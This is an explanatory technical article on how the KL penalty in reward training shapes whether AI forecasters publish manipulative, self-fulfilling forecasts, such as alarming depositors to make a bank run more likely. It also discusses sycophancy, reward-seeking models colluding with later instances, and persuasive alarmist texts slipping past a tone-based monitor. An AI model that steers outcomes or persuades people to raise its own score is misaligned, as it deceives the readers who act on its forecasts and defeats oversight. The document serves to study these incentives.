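# How the KL coefficient governs the advantage of manipulative forecasts in reward-tilted predictors

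## What is a reward-tilted predictor?

A reward-tilted predictor is a forecasting model that has been trained to make forecasts that score well, with a penalty that keeps it close to the model it started from. If forecasts have no effect on the world, this training mostly makes them more accurate. Its effect is less simple when people act on a forecast before the outcome is known.

Take a newspaper whose AI model publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the number and decide whether to withdraw their money, and the newspaper later scores the model on whether the run happened. The case comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, who attach a formula to it. If the model publishes the probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

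f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)·(p − 0.6)·(p − 0.9)

Publishing a forecast of 30% calms depositors slightly, and the true chance is then about 25%, while a forecast of 75% alarms them slightly and leads to a true chance of about 77%. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called performative. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are exactly right once people have reacted to them, so each is a fixed point, or self-fulfilling forecast.

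We can add to the original example the assumption that the chance of a run would have been 60% if the newspaper had published nothing. A model that publishes 60% is then correct, but so is one that publishes 90%, because its forecast frightens depositors and raises the chance of a run to 90%. The model that publishes 90% will get the better score on average.

### Forecasters and scoring rules

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a probability distribution over everything it might write. When asked about the bank, it might answer "60%" in 98 runs out of 100 and "90%" in the other two. The 60% is a claim about the bank, while 0.98 is the probability that the model makes that claim. We write y for an answer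 and π(y) for the probability that the model gives it.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained such a forecaster in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and 7,076 questions drawn from the news. The model attempted each question eight times, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability. The training algorithm then made the attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. All the events had already resolved, so no forecast could affect its own outcome. The bank's case requires the forecast to be scored after readers have seen it.

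The most common score is the Brier reward, −(p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes another language-model forecaster, uses it in its main experiments. A 0.9 forecast of a bank run scores −0.01 if the run occurs and −0.81 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores −0.105 if the run occurs and −2.303 if it does not. The logarithmic score penalizes confident misses far more heavily. A 0.99 forecast of a run that does not occur scores about −4.6 under the logarithmic score and −0.98 under Brier.

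Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its true belief. For the Brier reward this takes one line of algebra. If the event has probability q, the expected reward of reporting p is

−(p − q)² − q·(1 − q)

The second term does not contain p, so the best report is p = q. When q is 0.6, reporting 0.6 earns −0.24 on average, and exaggerating to 0.9 earns −0.33.

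But that argument treats q as fixed. In the bank's case, a report of 0.9 raises q to 0.9, so the first term becomes zero and the expected reward is −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. The alarming forecast now beats the honest one by 0.15 because a 90% event is easier to predict than a 60% event. Below, "manipulative" describes a forecast that scores better than the honest alternative because of its effect on the outcome, and the manipulation gain, Δ, is the difference in expected score.

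### The penalty for leaving the base model

Developers often do not let training chase the score freely. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training, the base model π₀, and charge the trained model for drifting away from it. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

To compute the KL divergence, we draw answers from the trained model, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each one is than it was under the base model, and average the results. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) writes the divergence as this same average. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the trained model often gives answers that the base model almost never gave. If the newspaper's base model gives the answer "90%" with probability 0.02 and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9.

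The KL penalty entered language-model training for reasons unrelated to forecasting. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model using rewards from a second model that had learned to imitate human judgments. Their reasons for including the KL term included keeping the outputs varied and coherent, and keeping the trained model within the range where the learned reward was still valid. On the last point, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that only maximizes a learned reward may exploit the reward's errors.

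For forecasters this last reason is much weaker, since the score comes from events and there is no learned judge to fool. Turtel and colleagues deliberately left the penalty out because they wanted the scoring rule alone to determine the incentive, and a penalty trades forecast quality against closeness to the old model. Their Brier-trained model improved the average squared error on held-out questions from 0.186 to 0.165, and a penalized optimum would generally lose some of that kind of improvement. Anyone who proposes a KL penalty as protection against manipulative forecasts should therefore expect to lose some accuracy, and needs to know how much protection the penalty gives.

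With the penalty in place, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E[score] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of drift.

### Where the exponential comes from

The distribution that maximizes J has an exact formula. Let s(y) be the expected score of answer y, averaged over outcomes at the probabilities that hold after readers have seen y. Any influence of the forecast is therefore already inside s(y). Writing both parts of J as one sum gives

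J(π) = Σ π(y)·[ s(y) − β·ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

The score s(y) is the same thing as β·ln exp(s(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = β·Σ π(y)·ln( π₀(y)·exp(s(y)/β) / π(y) )

The products π₀(y)·exp(s(y)/β) do not yet sum to one. Call their sum Z, divide by it, and the result is a proper distribution:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y)·exp(s(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z·πᵦ(y) back into the previous line leaves

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖πᵦ)

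The first term does not depend on π. The second term subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals πᵦ, so πᵦ uniquely maximizes J. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives nearly the same proof. The reweighting is an exponential tilt, and πᵦ is the reward-tilted predictor. The last line also implies that every other distribution's J is below the maximum by β times that distribution's divergence from πᵦ.

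As a check, suppose the newspaper's model can give only two answers. "60%" has a base probability of 0.98 and an expected Brier reward of −0.24, while "90%" has a base probability of 0.02 and an expected Brier reward of −0.09. If β is 0.05, the reward gap of 0.15 divided by β is 3, and exp(3) is about 20. The tilt therefore multiplies the odds of "90%" by about 20, from 0.0204 to 0.41, which gives it a probability of 29%. Computing J directly for several candidate models confirms that this is the best mix.

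| Probability of answering "90%" | Expected score | KL from base model | J at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (base model) | −0.237 | 0 | −0.2370 |
| 10% | −0.225 | 0.084 | −0.2292 |
| 29% (the tilt) | −0.196 | 0.549 | −0.2238 |
| 50% | −0.165 | 1.273 | −0.2286 |
| 100% | −0.090 | 3.912 | −0.2856 |

Moving all the way to the alarming answer more than halves the expected loss, but the KL penalty for moving that far is larger than the gain in score.

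### Reading the coefficient

As β grows, s(y)/β shrinks toward zero for every answer, so the exponential factors all approach 1 and the tilted model approaches the base model. At β = 1, the newspaper's model outputs "90%" with probability 2.3%, hardly more than before training. As β falls toward zero, probability concentrates on the best-scoring answer, which has more than 99.99% of it at β = 0.01. If several answers tie for best, they keep their base-model proportions in Dymetman's limit. The bank example has such a tie if "10%" is added to the possible answers, because a self-fulfilling 10% also earns −0.09. If the base model output "10%" three times as often as "90%", the tilted model would, for tiny β, output "10%" about 75% of the time and "90%" about 25%.

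An answer with zero base probability cannot appear at any positive β, however well it would score. This restriction rarely rules out an answer from a language model entirely. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, language models usually give every token some probability, though whole sequences can be astronomically unlikely.

Differences in notation, such as the scale of the score, can invalidate comparisons between papers. For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic score used by Oesterheld and colleagues equals twice the Brier reward plus one. The added constant cancels in the tilt but the factor of two does not, so a KL coefficient of 0.05 with the Brier reward is equivalent to 0.1 with their score.

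The other is worse because it reverses the direction. Several papers use β for the strength of the tilt and write the penalty as (1/β)·KL, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) both do this. The second paper applies a two-answer tilt to a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and it was restricted to the correct answer and the user's. Without the tilt, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The researchers then tilted it toward the ratings of a judge that favoured agreement with the user, computing the result from the model's answer probabilities without any training. At a β of 4, the error rate rose to 37.7%. That β is a KL coefficient of 0.25 in the notation above, so a reader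 who took 4 for the coefficient would get the exponent wrong by a factor of 16.

The tilt can also be read as a Bayesian update. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as a prior and exp(s(y)/β) as the weight of the evidence for each answer, which makes πᵦ the posterior. With the logarithmic score, β = 1 and one event that has already resolved, this is exactly Bayes' rule, because each forecast is weighted by the probability it gave to what happened. If a run occurred, the model's probability of answering "90%" would rise from 2% to about 3%. The reading fits performative forecasts less well, because depositors supply part of the evidence for "90%" by reacting to it, whereas in an ordinary update the evidence does not depend on which hypothesis is announced.

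### Incentive, tendency and intent

In the two-answer example, Δ is an incentive of 0.15. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say informally that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour raises the reward a system receives in training. Here the scoring rule and the depositors together determine Δ, and changing β does not affect it.

The 29% is the model's tendency to manipulate, meaning how often it gives the manipulative forecast. It depends on Δ, β and the base rate of manipulation, ε, which is the probability the base model already gave to such forecasts, here 2%. The difference of 27 percentage points is the excess tendency, the part that outcome-scored training added. An incentive to manipulate need not produce any excess tendency. Carroll and colleagues list limited data, too little training and convergence to a poor local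 optimum among the reasons a system may never act on an incentive. Whether trained forecasters come near the tilted optimum is a separate, empirical question. A model can also have a tendency to manipulate without an incentive, because it can pick up alarmist habits from the human text it imitates.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The formula for πᵦ includes no such reasoning or planning. One model might forecast 29% because it worked out how depositors would respond, while another, with no representation of depositors, might do so because high numbers happened to score well on past banks. To tell them apart, one would have to change how the forecast affects the world, for instance so that a high number reassures the newspaper's readers, and see whether the model's forecasts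 adapt.

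## How much score can a forecast gain by influencing its own outcome?

The size of Δ depends on how strongly the world responds to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues generalize the bank's formula to an arbitrary response function f, which maps the published probability to the event's resulting probability. If nobody reacts to the forecast, f is constant and the ordinary theory of proper scoring applies.

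A report p is a fixed point if f(p) = p. It is performatively optimal if no other report has a higher expected score once its own effect is counted. For the Brier reward, the quantity to maximize is the earlier expected reward with f(p) in place of the fixed probability q:

R(p) = −(p − f(p))² − f(p)·(1 − f(p))

The first term is the forecast's error measured against the probability it brings about. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows that probability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace the incentive to the second term, which a forecaster with influence can reduce. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the same concern about any AI system that only answers questions, if its developers judge it on accuracy.

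If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, but if it jumps, it may have none. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a Covid forecast where policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above 50% is followed by few infections, and any other forecast by many. The best available report is 50%, which scores −0.25 and misses by 50 points. Influence lowers this forecaster's score, since an observer whose forecast stayed secret could predict the outcome perfectly.

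### The bank run in numbers

At a fixed point the error term is zero, so the expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p). The table also includes three reports that are not fixed points.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier reward | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 | −0.316 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 | −0.325 |
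| 97% | 93.6% | −0.061 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 | −∞ |

Moving from 60% to 90% gains 0.15 under the Brier reward and 0.348 under the logarithmic score, and moving from 60% to 10% gains the same amounts. Among fixed points, both scores are higher when the bank's fate is more predictable, whether it is likely to survive or fail.

All three fixed points are honest by the standard of Oesterheld and colleagues, because each matches the probability after publication. The 90% forecast counts as manipulative here only because we assume the chance would otherwise have been 60%. If the chance had been 90% anyway, the same forecast would gain nothing from its influence, so any figure for Δ needs a stated baseline.

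Under the Brier reward, the best report is 100%, rather than any of the three. This forecast raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, so it overstates the danger by 5.4 points. That error lowers the score by only 0.003, while the remaining uncertainty falls from 0.09 to 0.051. The gain over the 60% forecast is 0.186. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 100% would score minus infinity if no run happened, so the best report is about 97%, with a gain of 0.421. These exaggerated reports also break the tie between safety and failure. Under the Brier reward, the best reassuring forecast is about 3%, which earns −0.078, compared with −0.054 for the 100% forecast. A forecaster free to publish any number would therefore do better by alarming the depositors.

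For a single yes-or-no question, Δ cannot exceed 0.25 under the Brier score when the honest alternative is accurate, because an accurate forecast has an expected reward of at least −0.25 and no forecast can score above zero. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, and it rises to ln k for a question with k possible outcomes.

### Why the best report is rarely accurate

The exaggeration in the bank's case is typical. Setting the derivative of R to zero shows that the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, must satisfy

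p − f(p) = (p − ½)·f′(p)

where f′(p) is the slope of the response, meaning how much the event's probability moves per unit of change in the report. At a fixed point the left side is zero. The right side is zero only if the report is exactly 50% or the slope happens to vanish there. Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a theorem about every twice-differentiable, strictly proper score. If a suitably smooth random process generates f, then with probability one no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and a fixed point.

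*Incentivizing honest performative predictions* grew out of a forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, 2022), which explains the result with a betting market. Suppose a trader buys contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, at every price up to their own probability for the event. Buying one more contract at a small expected loss can still be profitable overall if the purchase makes the event slightly more likely, because that raises the value of all the contracts already bought. A proper score is equivalent to a schedule of such trades, so a forecaster who can influence the event keeps buying at prices above the probability they believe.

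By the same equation, if the slope is never steeper than L, the best report under the Brier reward differs from the resulting probability by at most L/2. For the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22·L. When L is 0.25, these limits are 12.5 and about 5.5 percentage points. In simulations with straight-line responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reach the limits for slopes up to 0.5. With steeper slopes, the maximum error falls because the event's probability follows the report closely and the report cannot go below 0 or above 1.

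### How influence turns into score

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies two simple ways an event's probability can respond to a forecast. In the first, which Chan calls drift, the probability starts at p and moves a fraction α of the way toward the expert's forecast, as when a forecast of high inflation makes people buy early. In the second, reversion, extreme forecasts push the probability back toward one half, as when supporters of a candidate with a near-certain win stay home on election day. Chan proves that in both cases, under any strictly proper scoring rule, reporting p does not even locally maximize the expected score unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

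For drift with the Brier reward and α below one half, Chan gives the best report in closed form:

p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α)

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. Take an event with a probability of 80% and a drift of 0.2. The formula gives a report of 90%, which moves the true probability to 82%. The forecaster has exaggerated by 8 points relative to the new truth, and its expected reward has risen from −0.160 to −0.154. In general the gain, where no cut-off applies, is

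Δ = α²(2p − 1)² / (4(1 − 2α))

so for weak influence, halving α cuts the gain to about a quarter.

The forecast in the drift example is off by 8 points and gains 0.006, while the bank's 90% forecast is exactly accurate and gains 0.15. The gain is smaller under drift because there is only one fixed point and the forecaster can move the world only a little, whereas the bank's depositors create a second, much more predictable equilibrium to move to. The exponential tilt depends on the score gain, so the accuracy or calibration of forecasts alone does not show how large the incentive to manipulate is.

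Boeken and colleagues give a case where even a complete record of forecasts and outcomes would not reveal the manipulation. To adapt their example, suppose a city is choosing between two programmes, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. The city asks for a forecast for each and adopts the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the city adopts the first programme and the forecaster scores −0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first programme 20%, the city adopts the second, for which the 25% forecast is exactly right, and the forecaster scores about −0.19. Because the city never tries the first programme, no outcome contradicts the false forecast.

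Chan also considers audits, which penalize a forecaster more the further its report is from the original probability. If the expected penalty is the square of that distance, the best report in the drift example falls from 90% to about 84%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 80%, but no finite penalty brings it all the way. Chan's remedy is to give the forecaster a constant reward regardless of the outcome and rely on the audit alone. This requires an auditor who can tell how far the report was from the truth, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

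The audit measures honesty against the probability before publication, but Oesterheld and colleagues use a different standard. The two standards agree under drift but can differ widely under reversion. If an event starts at 90%, publishing a 90% forecast lowers its probability to about 64% in Chan's model, so the forecast that the audit would reward is about 26 points too high once published.

### What a different scoring rule can change

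A commenter on the forum post asked whether a scoring rule could give every honest forecast the same expected score, so that no outcome would be worth steering toward. No strictly proper rule can do this. Let G(p) be an honest forecaster's expected score when the event has probability p. A classical theorem states that a score is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex G. A strictly convex function cannot be constant, so under every strictly proper score some fixed points earn more than others.

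A designer can choose where G is high. The rule with G(p) = p² is strictly proper, and its expected score at a fixed point rises with the probability. It equals the Brier reward plus a bonus of 1 whenever the event occurs. When the forecaster has no influence, the bonus doesn't change which report is best. In the bank's case, it rewards the forecaster for making the run more likely. The 90% forecast now scores 0.45 more than the 60% forecast, with 0.30 of that coming from the bonus, and the 10% and 90% forecasts no longer tie.

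The inaccuracy of the best report is easier to control, at least for two outcomes. If another scoring rule replaces the Brier reward, the factor p − ½ in the equation above becomes G′(p)/G″(p). The numerator is the incentive to move toward better-scoring worlds, and the denominator sets the penalty for being wrong. If G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, the ratio is 1/K at every p, so a large enough K makes the error as small as desired.

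The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. To guarantee an error below one percentage point when the slope can be as high as 0.5, K must be 50. A small honest mistake near 67% then loses about 4,000 times as many points as the same mistake near 50%, so a model trained on this score would have almost no incentive to distinguish 45% from 55%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. The incentive to choose the highest fixed point also remains, because the exponential curve always rises with p.

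With three or more outcomes and weak influence, the error that must be tolerated shrinks no faster than in proportion to L, whatever proper score the designer picks. Boeken and colleagues reach another impossibility result for forecasts conditional on an action. Even if the forecast affects the outcome only by changing which action people take, no ordinary scoring rule that distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones makes correct reporting optimal for every way people might respond. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that lead to fixed points without rewarding influence, but those methods change what the training optimizes and leave the score unchanged.

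### How strong is the influence in practice?

To estimate typical errors with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random response functions for questions with five possible outcomes. Each function averaged five random probability distributions, one per outcome, weighted by the probability the forecast gave to that outcome. Of these runs, 948 finished within the time limit. The best report under the quadratic score was on average 0.100 away from the probabilities it produced, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount gives about that distance. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138.

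The size of the error correlated only moderately with the strength of the response (about 0.31) and more strongly with how uneven the fixed point was (0.41). That fits the two-outcome equation, where the pull toward exaggeration grows with distance from one half.

These numbers apply to a world that responds very strongly to forecasts. In the simulation, changing a confident forecast from one outcome to another replaces the whole distribution with an unrelated one, and few published forecasts have that much influence. The simulations also measure inaccuracy, which can be large when the score gain is small, as the bank and drift examples show.

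*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) gives a rough figure for how much accuracy a prediction can gain by influencing people. In one of its experiments, 201 participants chose between taking one box and taking two in each of five rounds. After each round, they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and their earnings. The AI's prediction policy never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants adapted to it. The rise came from the participants for whom the AI always predicted two boxes, while accuracy stayed about the same when it always predicted one.

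A forecaster that states these rates as its probabilities gains about 0.008 in Brier reward per choice from the improvement, since 0.507 × 0.493 is about 0.250 and 0.592 × 0.408 is about 0.242. This pooled figure understates the effect in the group that responded, but it is only about one eighteenth of the bank's 0.15, and it took five rounds of feedback to reach. The gain is small because expected Brier reward changes little with accuracy near 50%. The same 8.5-point increase from 85% to 93.5% would be worth 0.067.

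Public forecasts about markets or elections might have stronger effects, but a laboratory choice task cannot show whether they do. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an AI whose recession forecast damages investor sentiment, and calls for research into such self-fulfilling forecasts.

### The units of the gain

Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant does not change which report is best, with or without influence, but it multiplies Δ and the exponent of the tilt by that constant. The quadratic score of Oesterheld and colleagues doubles every Brier difference, so the bank's gain under it is 0.30. With β held at 0.05, this change of units would raise the two-answer model's probability of publishing "90%" from 29% to 89%.

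The logarithmic score would raise it to about 96%. Most of this score's apparent extra incentive to manipulate, compared with the Brier reward, comes from a difference in units. Near 60%, it penalizes a small honest error about 2.1 times as heavily as the Brier reward does, and its manipulation gain is 2.3 times as large. After rescaling the two scores so that they punish small errors near 60% equally, the logarithmic gain is only about 11% larger. A developer who switched from one score to the other would therefore need to adjust β as well.

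Rescaling the score cannot lower the gain from influencing the outcome relative to the reward for accuracy. Halving the score halves Δ, but it also halves the reward for learning something true about the bank. If β is unchanged, the KL penalty then limits both kinds of improvement more strongly.

### One forecast, many questions

The ceiling of 0.25 applies to a single question. The forum post briefly mentions that an AI's influence may compound if it makes many predictions, and under a KL penalty this compounding would have a precise consequence.

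Suppose the newspaper's model first publishes its forecast about the bank and then, in the same training episode, answers 20 more questions that depend on it, such as whether the bank's shares will halve, whether the regulator will step in, or whether a rival will make an offer. Suppose also that a near-certain run makes these questions easier to predict, raising the expected Brier reward on each by 0.01. If training credits the total score to the whole episode, the alarming first forecast gains 0.15 on its own question and 0.20 across the other 20.

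The KL divergence of a whole episode is the sum of the expected divergences at each answer. If the base model forecasts the 20 later questions well, the model can answer them exactly as the base model would in the same situation, which adds nothing to the divergence. For a model that always publishes "90%", the first answer still contributes about 3.9, whether or not the 20 questions follow. One influential forecast that improves n later scores by Δ each therefore gains about nΔ for a single KL penalty. Manipulating n unrelated events with n separate forecasts would also gain nΔ, but it would incur the KL penalty n times, so the balance between gain and penalty would be the same as for one question.

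Small effects can become important when they add up over many questions. If the shift in the box experiment gained 0.008 on each later question, it would take about 18 questions to match the gain from the bank run.

Whether the factor of n appears depends on how developers assign credit. Turtel and colleagues scored each attempt only on its own question, so a forecast's effects on other questions would not have changed its reward. Dividing the total reward by the number of questions would also remove the factor of n, if the KL penalty were still summed over answers. The risk is greatest for systems that make long sequences of linked forecasts and receive a summed reward at the end.

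### Self-fulfilling forecasts from reward-seeking models

Developers might link forecasts on purpose, as in a proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026) considers a model that pursues only rewards it will receive soon. Asked in August about a November election, such a model may produce reasoning that looks impressive now, because the result will come too late to affect its reward. Arun suggests asking for a chain of forecasts. In August the model predicts its September forecast, in September its October forecast, and in October the election result. Developers reward each forecast by comparing it with the next one, and the last by comparing it with the result.

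Arun lists influence on the outcome as one of the conditions under which the method can fail. In Arun's hypothetical example, several AI laboratories use the system to predict whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. It forecasts that most will speed up. Each laboratory concludes that it can't slow down alone, and speeds up too. The forecast proves accurate, mainly because the laboratories read it. The example includes no numbers, but we can illustrate the gain with the Brier formula. If the chance of caution was 50% before the forecast, and publishing a forecast of 10% lowered it to 10%, the forecaster's expected Brier score would improve by 0.16.

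If developers use squared error for every comparison, the chain does not multiply this gain. For honest forecasts, the expected squared changes between successive forecasts, plus the expected squared error of the last one, add up to q(1 − q), the same expected loss as a single forecast made at the start. A self-fulfilling forecast in August reduces that total once, with the reduction spread over the months. A model that optimizes only its next reward would gain only the part that falls before September. The 20 questions about the bank are different because each one adds a new uncertainty that the first forecast can reduce.

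Arun also suggests that the model might cooperate with its own later instances to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious this is. Repeatedly answering one question gives the model little influence over the world, unless its answers strongly affect what readers do. The problem may become much harder if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. A system that trades, writes news or advises the laboratories from August to November can influence the outcome through all of those activities, so a response function that includes only the published number would underestimate its possible gain. Developers could prevent this by using the model only for forecasts, but Arun expects that to severely limit its usefulness when the gaps between forecasts are long.

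## How does a given gain change the probability of a manipulative forecast?

The newspaper's model can write thousands of texts that end in "90%", each with its own reasoning. If depositors look only at the number, all of these texts have the same expected score, so the exponential tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. We can therefore add up their probabilities and work with two classes of answers. Manipulative answers have total base probability ε, and honest answers have the remaining 1 − ε. Suppose for now that every honest answer has expected score s and every manipulative answer has expected score s + Δ.

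Summing the tilted probabilities within each class gives

P(manipulative) = ε·exp((s + Δ)/β) / Z

P(honest) = (1 − ε)·exp(s/β) / Z

Dividing one by the other cancels both Z and s:

P(manipulative) / P(honest) = [ε/(1 − ε)]·exp(Δ/β)

So the tilt multiplies the odds of manipulation by exp(Δ/β). As a probability, this is

P(manipulative) = ε·exp(Δ/β) / (1 − ε + ε·exp(Δ/β))

Since s has dropped out, the difficulty of the question matters only through its effect on Δ. The number of different texts in each class doesn't matter, and the texts within a class keep the proportions they had in the base model.

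The table applies the formula to the bank, where moving the forecast from 60% to 90% gains 0.15 in Brier reward. We assume a base rate of 0.001, or one manipulative forecast in a thousand. We calculated the figures for an exact optimum, and nobody has measured them in a trained model.

| KL coefficient β | Factor on the odds | Probability of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.45% |
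| 0.05 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 0.03 | 148 | 12.9% |
| 0.02 | 1,808 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 3.3 million | 99.97% |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would raise the rate of manipulative forecasts by about a third of a percentage point, and a sample of 100 forecasts at β = 0.1 would probably contain none. Lowering β again to 0.01 would make almost every forecast manipulative. The log odds of a manipulative forecast increase linearly with 1/β, but the probability changes little until the factor multiplying the odds is large enough to offset the low base rate. The probability then climbs from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.032 to 0.016.

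### The even-odds coefficient

Setting the odds to one and solving for β gives the coefficient at which the model is equally likely to manipulate and to be honest:

β* = Δ / ln((1 − ε)/ε)

For the bank, β* is 0.15/6.91, or 0.0217. A model that always manipulates, but keeps the base model's relative probabilities among manipulative forecasts, has a KL divergence of ln(1/ε), or 6.908. A model that is always honest has a divergence of ln(1/(1 − ε)), or 0.001. Switching from honesty to manipulation therefore raises the score by 0.15 and the divergence by about 6.91. At β*, the penalty on the extra divergence equals the gain in score, so the two models have the same value of J.

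Neither constant honesty nor constant manipulation is optimal at β*. An even mix of the two beats both by β*·ln 2, or 0.015, because it provides half the gain while staying much closer to the base model than constant manipulation does. β* is also a poor safety threshold, because manipulation can be far more likely than in the base model even when the coefficient is well above β*. At twice β*, the odds of manipulation are the square root of the base odds. In the bank's case, this gives a probability of 3.1%, about 30 times the base rate, although honest answers still dominate.

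The threshold β* also changes with Δ. The alarming forecast that made 20 later questions easier to predict had a total gain of 0.35 in one training episode. With the same base rate, this gain raises β* to 0.051. At a coefficient of 0.05, the probability of the manipulative forecast is now 52%, compared with 2% for the single question.

Dandapanthula and colleagues use the same threshold in a theorem about judges that overrate rare bad outputs. In their model, bad outputs have a total base probability of ε and the judge overrates them by a margin γ. The theorem assumes that training is strong enough to expose the judge's errors, which in the notation used here means a KL coefficient of at most γ/ln((1 − ε)/ε). At or below that value, at least half of the tilted model's answers are bad.

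The trivia experiment also shows how well a single base rate and a single gain can summarize many different questions. Across its 58 questions, tilting the model toward a judge that favoured agreement with the user raised the error rate from 3.08% to 6.37% at a coefficient of 1. This increase corresponds to an average gap of 0.76 on the judge's scale from −1 to 1. We can put this gap into the odds formula to predict the error rates at other coefficients.

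| KL coefficient | Error rate the researchers computed | Prediction from a gap of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 12.7% |
| 0.25 | 37.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.125 | 89.5% | 93.3% |

The predictions are close but increasingly too high, because the questions differ in base rate and gap, and some respond later than we'd expect from the average. The agreement isn't evidence about whether training would produce these rates, since each question follows the formula by construction. But it suggests that a developer who knows the error rate at one coefficient can roughly extrapolate to others, if the gaps are as similar across questions as they were here.

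### When scores vary within a class

Real answers in the same class rarely have the same expected score. Shapira and colleagues derive the general result while studying sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief because a learned reward favours agreement. Their Theorem 1 covers any bounded measure of behaviour, g(y), such as the number of points by which a forecast exaggerates. In the notation used here, the tilt changes the average of g by

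Cov(g(y), exp(s(y)/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers from the base model. A behaviour becomes more common when it goes together with large exponential weights.

If g marks the answers in one class, this reduces to their Corollary 2. Let m₁ be the average of exp(s(y)/β) over the base model's manipulative answers and m₀ the same average over its honest answers. The tilt multiplies the odds of manipulation by m₁/m₀. When the answers within each class all have the same score, m₁/m₀ is again exp(Δ/β).

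Taking the average after the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores when β is small. Suppose, in the bank's case, that depositors believe an alarming forecast only if the accompanying text is convincing. One alarming text in ten convinces them, and its 90% forecast brings about a 90% chance of a run, for an expected Brier reward of −0.09. The other nine leave the chance at 60%, so the same forecast earns −0.33. The average alarming text scores −0.306, which is worse than the honest −0.24. If alarming texts of both kinds have a total base probability of 0.001, the tilt has these effects:

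| KL coefficient β | Factor on the odds of an alarming text | Probability of an alarming text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.094% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.081% |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.22% |
| 0.02 | 181 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 327,000 | 99.7% |

At a KL coefficient of 0.1, training seems to make the model less alarmist. Below about 0.076, the effect reverses because the convincing texts outweigh the failures. A developer who extrapolated from higher coefficients to lower ones would therefore predict the wrong direction.

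The decline in alarming texts at a KL coefficient of 0.1 hides a rise in manipulative ones. Only the convincing texts count as manipulative here, because only they score better through their influence. Their probability rises from 0.01% to 0.045%, while the unconvincing ones become rarer. A monitor that flags forecasts by their tone would therefore flag fewer of them even though manipulation had increased. At a coefficient of 0.02, nearly all the remaining alarming texts are convincing, so the tilt has also selected for persuasive writing.

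In general, an effective gain, β·ln(m₁/m₀), replaces Δ in the odds formula. For large β it approaches the difference between the two classes' average scores, here −0.066. For small β it approaches the difference between their best scores, here 0.15. At β = 0.02 it is 0.104, which is 0.15 minus β·ln 10, because only one alarming text in ten is convincing.

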